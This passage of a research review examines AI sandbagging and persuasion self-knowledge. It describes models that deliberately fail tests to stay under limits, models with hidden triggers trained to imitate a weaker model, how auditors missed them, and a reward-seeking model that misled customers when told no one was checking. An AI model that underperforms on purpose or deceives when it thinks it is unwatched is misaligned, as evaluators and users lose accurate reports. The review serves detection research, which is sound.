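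GPT-4o mini came closer to failing every arithmetic question than to scoring just below the limit in its warning. That warning applied at three right answers out of ten, so the model could safely have got two right (20%), but it scored 4%.

Chaudhary then tested whether the reasoning caused the wrong answers. He took 2,419 questions that GPT-4o mini or Llama had answered correctly in the comparison runs but incorrectly after the forceful warning. He replaced the model's reasoning with its reasoning on the same question from the comparison run, and let it answer again. In 99.3% of cases, the original reasoning had shown signs of deliberate underperformance and the replacement restored the right answer.

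That figure is weaker evidence of deliberate failure than it seems. In the example Chaudhary gives, the replacement reasoning states that the correct answer is D, so the model only had to copy it. The same replacement would probably have corrected an accidental arithmetic error too. The original reasoning is better evidence, because in it the model finds the right answer and then rejects it.

On harder subjects, the models often seemed to plan a wrong answer but gave the right one. When GPT-4o mini's later reasoning showed signs of intent to miss a question it had answered correctly in the comparison runs, it still submitted the right answer 4% of the time in arithmetic, 42% in word problems and 78% in science and technology. In one case it wrote that it would choose $25,300, then submitted the correct answer, $23,000.

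Chaudhary suggests that the model's knowledge of the subject overrode its plan. But he counted reasoning as evidence of intent if it showed either a strategy or awareness of the evaluation. Some of the 78% may therefore be cases where the model noticed the test but never planned to fail.

Either way, poor self-knowledge doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini scored as high as 68% on these questions. If it had worked out an answer to each one and then picked one of the other three options at random, it would have scored about 6%. It would have been right only when its first answer was wrong and its replacement happened to be correct.

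A model that solves the question first also leaves evidence for anyone who can read its reasoning. A keyword search would have missed some of it. On word problems, 21% of GPT-4o mini's deliberate failures used none of the 22 suspicious terms on Chaudhary's list, and only another language model reading the reasoning identified them.

### Copying a weaker model's mistakes

A model can also underperform without working out the right answer or planning to avoid it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed, and a team of auditors tried to identify those two.

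The two underperforming models, nicknamed Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The first team trained them to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless a hidden trigger restored their full ability. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on computer-security challenges. The researchers could use the trigger to confirm that the models still had their full abilities.

One question asked how many musical instruments someone had, given a list that included a clarinet, four chairs and five trombones. With its full ability restored, Cedar correctly answered 11. When underperforming, it counted the trombones as one instrument, included the chairs even after noting that they weren't instruments, and answered 8. The small model also failed to count the trombones separately, and answered 6. Cedar made a similar kind of mistake without copying the small model's answer,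 on a task that was not in its training.

Cedar learned to imitate the small model's answers, so it didn't have to determine how many questions to fail, which ones, or what wrong answers to give. Its errors followed a realistic pattern because it learned them from an actual weak model, which gets hard questions wrong more often than easy ones.

Cedar did not use estimates of its own ability to decide which questions to fail, so overestimating its chances on every question would not have made it deliberately fail too many. Its score depended on how well it imitated the small model. Person-fit, the check for unlikely patterns of right and wrong answers, would probably have trouble detecting a good imitation, since the pattern would be normal for a model of lower ability.

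Taylor and colleagues conclude from an earlier trial round that underperformance is harder to detect when a model imitates the real mistakes of a weaker model rather than invented ones. In that round, the first team trained two underperforming models on answers that a model had produced when told to do badly. The auditors identified one by reading its answers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no innocent models. The comparison is imperfect because in the final round the first team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

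### What the auditors detected and missed

In the first phase of the final round, the auditors had 160 person-hours to study the models but could not train them. They relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They judged only Cedar fit for release and gave each of the three innocent models more than a 90% chance of underperforming. The rules of the game may have encouraged such extreme estimates.

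Some of the false accusations came from wrong expectations about what a model should score. One innocent model was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, padded to look larger. The auditors could compare it with the original, which they knew was innocent, but they suspected the copy because they expected a larger model to do better. Another innocent model scored 49.9% on difficult science questions, and an automated analysis treated this as a possible sign that it was aiming for 50%.

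They did correctly identify Oak in this phase, though partly for the wrong reason. They gave it a 75% chance of underperforming on the computer-security challenges, where it was in fact underperforming, but a 92% chance on a test of general reasoning, where it wasn't.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They repeatedly showed each model they trained the same correct solution to one test question, then checked whether its score rose. Cedar's scores rose so much that the auditors became 96% confident that it was underperforming. They also correctly ruled out underperformance in one of the other models.

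However, they lowered their estimate for Oak from 93% to 49%, so they ended up classifying only two of the five models correctly. They had run out of time to train Oak on the security challenges. Taylor and colleagues later found that this training would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points. The hidden trigger raised it by only 13 points, so the training would have revealed that Oak was underperforming but overstated by how much.

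The same method raised the scores of some models that weren't deliberately underperforming, in one case by ten points on the difficult science questions. Extra training can improve even these models, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* therefore recommends the method more for removing underperformance than for detecting it. The method may also be impractical for open-ended tasks, where perfect solutions are hard to write, and outside testers may not have permission to train the model.

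The auditors also had some evidence from the models' internal activity, which they measured with linear probes trained to distinguish models told to be honest from models told to be dishonest. The probe readings for Cedar were high across many tests. They were higher when Cedar was underperforming than when the trigger restored its ability, even after the researchers controlled for whether its answers were correct.

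The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, though this result might suggest that Cedar had some internal record that it was holding back. The probes also responded to double negatives in a model that wasn't holding back. When Cedar played noughts and crosses, they generally gave higher readings for games it played correctly than for games where it blundered.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have no clear concept that they are underperforming, because training gave them the behaviour directly. The AI Security Institute thinks a genuinely deceptive model would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform, which might make it easier to catch. Such a model would also have to work out its own pattern of mistakes. It could try to imitate a weaker model without being trained to, but most models have been poor at imitating weaker students when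 asked.

A developer who wants to hide a model's abilities can avoid most of these difficulties through training. The developer can choose a weaker model that scores below a legal limit and train the stronger one to imitate it. Neither step depends on how well the stronger model can predict its own performance.

### Whether the models have a motive

Researchers had given models reasons to underperform before these experiments. In 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, ran the test described at the start. A model with the goal of advancing mathematics had a reason to get no more than half the answers right. It only had to stay within that limit, which it could do by deliberately getting at least half the answers wrong.

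*Lessons from a Chimp*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, questions whether such experiments reveal a motive and compares them to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Herb Terrace, a psychologist, had hoped to show that a chimpanzee could use language, but when he reviewed recordings of its lessons, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting its signs. Researchers who write a story in which failing is the obvious thing to do may be prompting a language model in much the same way.

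The objection is strongest against the experiments by van der Weij and colleagues, who told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly. The lower scores may show only that models follow instructions. In Apollo's test, researchers gave the model a goal and a fact that made failure useful for reaching it. *Lessons from a Chimp* argues that this could still be instruction-following, because Apollo's researchers had no worked-out theory of how a model chooses between conflicting parts of a prompt.

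They suggest using a harmless story with the same structure. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If it wavered between the two as often as models waver between doing well and avoiding a penalty, researchers would not need a desire for self-preservation to explain why models waver over the penalty.

Chaudhary's three reasons for thinking that his models were not simply obeying are unconvincing. The first is that the mild warning had no effect, but that warning only described a consequence, while the forceful one ordered the model to score low. The second is that the models wrote about protecting their abilities, but this may have echoed the warning. The third is that they often failed to carry out their plans on harder questions, where he would expect an obedient model to comply just as well. But models don't follow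 instructions equally well on every task. For example, two of Cacioli's models largely ignored an explicit instruction to underperform.

The best reply to the objection is that a model's ability to underperform matters whether or not the model has a motive of its own, because a falsely low score misleads an evaluator either way. *Lessons from a Chimp* anticipates this reply and argues that a fully compliant model poses a different order of risk, because people can tell it what to do. But that is reassuring only if the person giving the instructions wants an honest score, and a developer trying to stay below a legal limit may not.

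Haroen and colleagues' results also suggest that Kimi was doing more than obeying the note's statement that it needed to score low. Kimi saw the same note before and after the further training, so if it had only been obeying, its behaviour should have changed little. Instead, it usually failed questions when it believed the threat and answered honestly when it didn't.

However, the researchers had also told Kimi to care only about helping users and to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. It may therefore have been checking whether the test was of that kind and following the instruction if it was. The experiment shows that a model's beliefs about a test can determine whether it underperforms, but the researchers supplied the motive.

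In a separate experiment on honesty, Haroen and colleagues used a version of GPT OSS 120B that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to seek rewards. The model played a sales assistant and earned a reward if a customer signed up. Nobody told it to pursue a hidden goal, though the researchers told it in the prompt that its developers would retrain it if they caught it misleading the customer.

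When the researchers told the model that no one was checking for dishonesty, it withheld important information from customers 9% of the time. After training on documents that made this claim more believable, it did so 33% of the time. When it expected a check, the rate stayed well below 1%. After the same training, the ordinary version of GPT OSS 120B withheld information less than 1% of the time, whether or not it expected a check. This is better evidence of a motive that doesn't come from instructions, although the model was misleading customers rather than lowering a test score.

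Haroen and colleagues first looked for models that would hide their aims without being trained or told to. They placed 13 open-weight reasoning models in situations where misbehaving would help them avoid a threat, such as being shut down. None reliably behaved well just because someone might be watching. Usually, they either refused to misbehave because it would be dishonest or misbehaved even though they knew it was a test.

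## Experiments on persuasion: predicting one's success and choosing tactics

Unlike success at solving a programming problem, a model's success at persuasion depends partly on the listener and, in a debate, on the opponent's skill. Researchers have asked models to estimate their chances of winning debates, and have measured how far models can shift a listener's opinion. They have paid much less attention to whether a model can tell which of its own tactics will work best.

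### Two debaters who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round debates on policy questions among ten language models. After every round, each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. They repeated the experiment with models debating copies of themselves, then again after telling these models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%.

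| | Average confidence after the first round | Average confidence after the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 73% | 83% |
| Copies of the same model | 64% | 75% |
| Copies told that their odds were exactly 50% | 50% | 57% |

In 62% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning.

The models were overconfident, and showing this doesn't require judging the debates. A debate has one winner, so the two sides' true chances of winning add up to 100% and average 50%. If the estimates average 73%, they are 23 points too high on average. Not having to judge the outcome is an advantage over the programming benchmarks, where faulty tests can make an agent look overconfident.

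The argument applies to the two debaters together, not to each one separately. Suppose a strong debater gives itself an 80% chance of winning and its weaker opponent gives itself 66%. Their average is 73%, but the strong debater may be exactly right and the weak one 46 points too high. This uncertainty disappears when a model debates a copy of itself. The two copies are equally skilled, so over many debates the model's estimates should average 50%, even if one side of the question is easier to argue.

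The increase in confidence from round to round is also a mistake. A debater may reasonably become more confident if its opponent makes a weak speech, but the opponent's chance of winning then falls by the same amount, so the average for the two sides should not change. When copies were told that their odds were even, they were no longer overconfident at the start, but their confidence still rose by 7 points, instead of 11.

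A debater may become more confident because it writes another speech for its own side in every round, and each speech adds reasons to think it will win. The Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested also became more confident as they worked on long programming tasks. But a debater reads its opponent's speeches too, which should make it less confident.

*CRAwDAD* (2025) describes something similar in pairs of models that argued about questions of cause and effect. When a model defended its answer against the other model's criticism, its confidence did not fall. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers had told the models to be confident and asked about confidence in an answer, not about the chance of winning. Models were also more easily persuaded by confident arguments, but the researchers couldn't tell whether those arguments were better or the models were just responding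 to the stated confidence. If sounding confident does help persuade, overconfidence may help a model win some debates even though it makes the model's forecasts less accurate.

The ratings in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment may not be the models' real beliefs. The researchers presented them as bets, and discuss a betting rule under which the best bet can differ from the debater's belief, as it can under the simpler of Fang and colleagues' scoring rules. However, the models told they had a 50% chance of winning started by betting 50, which suggests they treated the number as a probability.

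People are overconfident about debates as well. Prasad and Nguyen compare their models with human debaters, who put their chance of winning at 65% on average, with a standard deviation of 35 points. That average is eight points below the models' starting average against other models and about the same as their starting average against copies of themselves. With a spread that wide, some of the people must have put their chances below 50%. The comparison is loose because the people and the models were not in the same debates.

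### When both sides would rather fight

A model that overrates its chances in every debate may still argue as well as it can, but its overconfidence harms its decisions about whether to argue at all.

Suppose two copies of a model represent the two sides in a dispute over $100,000, and each side will have to pay $20,000 in costs if the case goes to court. If each copy estimates its own side's chance of winning at 64%, the claimant expects to receive $64,000 minus costs, or $44,000, and should accept any offer above that. The defendant expects to lose $36,000 plus costs, or $56,000, and should pay anything below that, so they can settle at $50,000.

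If the copies first argue the case for three rounds and their confidence rises to 75%, the claimant will accept no less than $55,000 and the defendant will offer no more than $45,000. They will therefore go to court and spend a total of $40,000, although neither has learned anything that should have changed the average of their estimates. Copies that knew their odds were even and finished the debate at 57% confidence would still settle.

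The example assumes that the models act on their stated confidence, as Barkan and colleagues' models mostly did when the stakes were even. It also assumes that neither side allows for its own overconfidence.

### Whether the more confident debater won

The debaters may still have been most confident in the debates they went on to win, but researchers can't check this without knowing who won.

In an appendix, Prasad and Nguyen report the verdicts of a jury of language models. The jury was unanimous in only 23 of the 60 debates (38.3%). The side opposing the motion won 43 debates (71.7%). If both sides had been equally likely to win, a result this uneven would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. This suggests that either the motions were easier to oppose than to defend or the jurors were biased towards the opposition.

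Someone who knew nothing about the debaters could therefore have predicted 72% of the verdicts by always choosing the opposition. A model might give higher estimates when it opposed the motion, and its confidence would then predict winning even if it couldn't judge its own skill. If it didn't take its side into account, it might look like a poor forecaster despite judging its strengths well. Prasad and Nguyen don't report any link between confidence and winning, and these verdicts would be weak evidence for one.

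A better experiment would have each pair of models debate every motion twice, swapping sides. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) balanced its results this way and found large differences in skill. OpenAI's o3 won 76% of its debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, so accurate forecasts of their own success would have been 76% for o3 and 24% for Gemini. If Gemini had given itself 73%, the typical estimate in the other experiment, it would have been 49 points too high.

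Differences of this size would let researchers test whether a model becomes less confident against a stronger opponent. The model's training data might include information about which of the two was considered more capable, so researchers would also have to test it against opponents it couldn't identify by name. Its estimate of their ability could then be based only on their speeches.

A limited search found no study of newer models' confidence in winning debates. The models in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment were available by June 2025, and the debates involving o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 measured how often the models won, not how often they expected to. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted its average score on visual tasks well, so current models may not be as overconfident about debates as those older models were.

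### Persuading well without knowing one's strengths

A model that persuades people well may not know which tactics suit it in particular. It could have learned what persuades people in general, or training could have given it effective habits without any knowledge of why they work.

Bayesian persuasion, a theory the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, leaves out the persuader's skill. A sender tries to influence a receiver by choosing what information to reveal. The receiver knows how the sender makes that choice and draws sensible conclusions from what it hears.

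Suppose 30 of a school's 100 graduates are excellent, and an employer will hire anyone who is at least 50% likely to be excellent. If the school publishes full results, the employer hires 30 graduates. If it publishes nothing, the employer hires none, because each graduate has only a 30% chance of being excellent. But if the school recommends all 30 excellent graduates and 30 of the others, half of the recommended graduates are excellent, so the employer hires all 60.

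To find this policy, the school has to know what the employer believes at the start and how sure the employer needs to be. It can do so without knowing whether it is good at telling stories or presenting figures. Real persuaders differ in these skills, but the example shows how much of the problem concerns the listener.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used this theory to measure and train persuasive models. One model tried to persuade another of a claim, and the listener gave its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The 475 claims came from collections of human arguments, including a debating website and a forum where people invite others to change their minds. In the main comparison, the listener was always Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. The table shows how many points the listener's position moved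 on average.

| Persuading model | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The best persuader moved the listener by about a fifth of the scale in three rounds. More capable models generally did better, but nobody asked any model to predict how far it would move the listener or which approach would work best, so the ranking doesn't show which models could make these predictions accurately.

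Large and small models also relied on the same kinds of tactic. When Cheng and You had a language model classify the messages, the most common strategies in both groups were giving evidence, appealing to credibility and stressing the impact of a decision. If those tactics work best for every model, general knowledge is enough to choose them; otherwise, some of the models chose badly. The classification didn't measure how well the tactics worked, so it can't show which is true.

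The training experiment is a clearer case of persuasion improving without self-prediction. Cheng and You trained Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, by rewarding it for moving the listener towards the claim. Over three rounds, the average shift rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The model also did better with two listeners that were not used in training. With Mistral-7B, the shift rose from 1.34 to 1.67 points under the better of two training methods, and with Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 0.80 to 0.87.

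The reward depended only on the listener's final position. A model trained this way could come to favour the tactics that work for it and still be unable to predict how well any one of them would work. This is the trial and error described earlier, except that training changes the model itself, so it doesn't have to remember its attempts.

A model may have difficulty predicting what persuades people even when the argument isn't its own. Cheng and You cite a 2024 study by Durmus and colleagues in which models' ratings of persuasiveness did not match human judgements well. A model that can't tell which of two finished arguments people will find more convincing will have trouble choosing a tactic before it has written either. The study is old, however, and current models may be better judges.

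### How much depends on the listener

In Cheng and You's results, changing the listener often made more difference than changing the persuader. In a single round, DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points and Mistral-7B by 1.48. Even the very small model, before any training, moved Mistral by 1.21 points. A persuader would therefore predict its success better from the listener's identity than from its own record.

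Differences between human listeners are probably harder to predict. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which persuaders tried to sway people's answers to questions about physics, logic and probability. Participants in three experiments also filled in a questionnaire designed to measure how easily they could be persuaded. Within each experiment, their scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to whether they gave in. When the researchers pooled the three experiments, people whose scores were one standard deviation higher were persuaded 3.9 percentage points more often.

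Most of that came from a single trait, need for cognition, a person's inclination to think hard. People with less of it were easier to persuade. By this estimate, a persuader that succeeds with 50% of average listeners would succeed with about 54% of those one standard deviation lower on the trait and 46% of those one standard deviation higher. Knowing the trait would therefore only slightly improve its predictions of whom it would persuade.

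Knowing that someone doesn't like to think hard might not help a persuader choose a tactic. If every tactic works slightly better on such people, the best one is the same for everyone. To adapt usefully, a persuader has to know that one tactic works better on some people and another works better on the rest. The questionnaire results describe how easy people were to persuade overall, so they don't show whether such differences exist.

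Cheng and You argue that the stronger models in their experiment did adapt. Their evidence is that the gap between strong and weak persuaders widened over three rounds, and that larger models' messages became less alike as a conversation went on. Both results could occur without a model responding to the listener's replies. Three messages may persuade better than one because they contain more arguments, and a model can vary its messages just to avoid repeating itself.

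Researchers could separate these explanations by showing a persuader replies from someone other than the person it is trying to persuade. If its second and third messages worked just as well, it was not adapting to its listener. If they worked much less well, it must have learned something useful from the real listener's replies.

The listener in most of these conversations was also a model. Cheng and You recruited 45 people, but only to read 149 transcripts and judge whether the listening model had reacted reasonably. A small model that moves 1.48 points after a single round is not much like a person with settled opinions, so a tactic that works on it may not work on other listeners.

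### A strength that differs between models

Self-knowledge is useful only if models differ in what works for them. The best evidence that they do comes from *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, which found that models debated better when they argued for the side they believed than when they argued against it. The difference was fairly small for o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash and larger for other models.

The size of the difference didn't simply follow from skill. The researchers rated the debaters with Elo scores, a chess rating system in which stronger players have higher scores. o3 was the strongest debater by far and Gemini was well below average, yet both lost relatively little by arguing against their beliefs. So a model that knows how good it is at debating can't work out from that alone how much it would lose by arguing against its beliefs.

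Suppose a model in a debate has to choose between the side it believes and the side that judges tend to favour. A model like o3 might do better on the judges' side, while one that argues poorly against its beliefs might do better on the side it believes. To choose well, either model would need to identify its belief, which it could do by answering the debate question, and estimate how much that belief affects its performance, which is harder without a record of past debates.

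A persuader often can't choose which side to argue, but it may still be able to choose its arguments. It might do better with the ones it finds convincing itself, though the experiment didn't test this. Ju and colleagues came closer to testing it, but the differences they found between models' best tactics may have come from the listeners.

### A test of tactic selection

A limited search also found no study in which a model predicts which of its own tactics will work best. The persuasion experiments measure how well models persuade, and the debate experiment measures how likely they think they are to win. The debaters' overconfidence doesn't show whether models can rank their tactics, because a model can overrate all of them and still rank them correctly.

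A suitable test would start with a few broad kinds of tactic, such as giving evidence, telling a personal story and appealing to credibility. Before writing anything, the model would estimate how far it would move each listener on each topic with each tactic. Then, in a separate conversation, the researchers would assign it a tactic at random. If the model always used the tactic it had picked, they couldn't learn how well the others would have worked. The conversations would be separate because the model might put more effort into a tactic it had just recommended.

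The researchers could measure each listener's opinion as *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes. People in that study rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the persuader argued against whichever way they leaned. A move from 70 to 55 would count as a shift of 15 points in the persuader's favour.

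The study also had a language model rate every message from 0 to 2 for its use of logic, emotion and the speaker's character. Similar ratings would show whether a model had used the tactic it was given. This matters because some models largely ignore instructions to change how they answer. If a model told to tell a story presented statistics instead, researchers would learn little about how well it persuades with stories.

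Suppose the test produced these average shifts for three hypothetical models:

| | Evidence | Personal story | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Model B | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Model C | 5 | 9 | 4 |

If the models picked tactics at random, they would move listeners by 5.9 points on average. They would move listeners by 6.7 points if they all used evidence, the best tactic on average, and by 8.0 if each model used its own best tactic.

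Beating a random pick is therefore not enough to show self-knowledge, because a model could do that by always choosing evidence, the tactic that usually works best. To show self-knowledge, a model would have to do better than it would by always using that tactic. In this example only model C could, because models A and B would choose evidence with or without self-knowledge.

Even that result might only show that C's skill at telling stories is obvious to anyone who reads its writing. The researchers should therefore ask a different model to pick a tactic for C, giving it the same information that C has, including examples of C's messages and any record of its past results. Binder and colleagues used this comparison for predictions of behaviour. If the other model also picks the story, C's choice needn't involve any special access to its own abilities. If the other model picks evidence instead,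 C's choice drew on information about itself that the other model didn't have.

The weaker result would still be worrying in practice, because a model that chooses the right tactic by reading its own record is just as persuasive as one that uses some form of introspection. But the two would call for different precautions, since a developer can keep a model from seeing its record.

Researchers should use separate conversations to identify the tactic that works best on average. If they chose the tactic and scored it on the same listeners, chance would inflate its score. If models can choose a different tactic for each listener, researchers should compare their choices with the tactic that works best on average for that kind of listener. Otherwise, a model that gave stories to one group and figures to another might only be applying what it had read about those groups.

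Assigning tactics at random also lets the researchers use the same listeners for more than one comparison. When model C tells a listener a story, the conversation counts towards C's own pick if C had picked the story for that listener, and towards the other model's pick if that model had. With three tactics, about a third of the conversations would count towards each way of choosing.

The test would still need many listeners. If individual shifts had a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 400 listeners per tactic to have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point difference between model C's story and its evidence. To detect the average gain of 1.3 points across all three models, they would need about 3,500 listeners in each group. They could run the test more efficiently by collecting the models' picks first and recruiting listeners only for the cases where a model's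 own pick differed from the others.

A first round of experiments could cheaply use simulated listeners like Cheng and You's to identify models whose tactics differ enough to be worth studying. Simulated listeners couldn't replace people, because the most effective tactic with Llama may be the least effective with a human audience. A model might also predict another language model's reactions from how it would respond itself, and so seem better at choosing tactics than it would be with a person.
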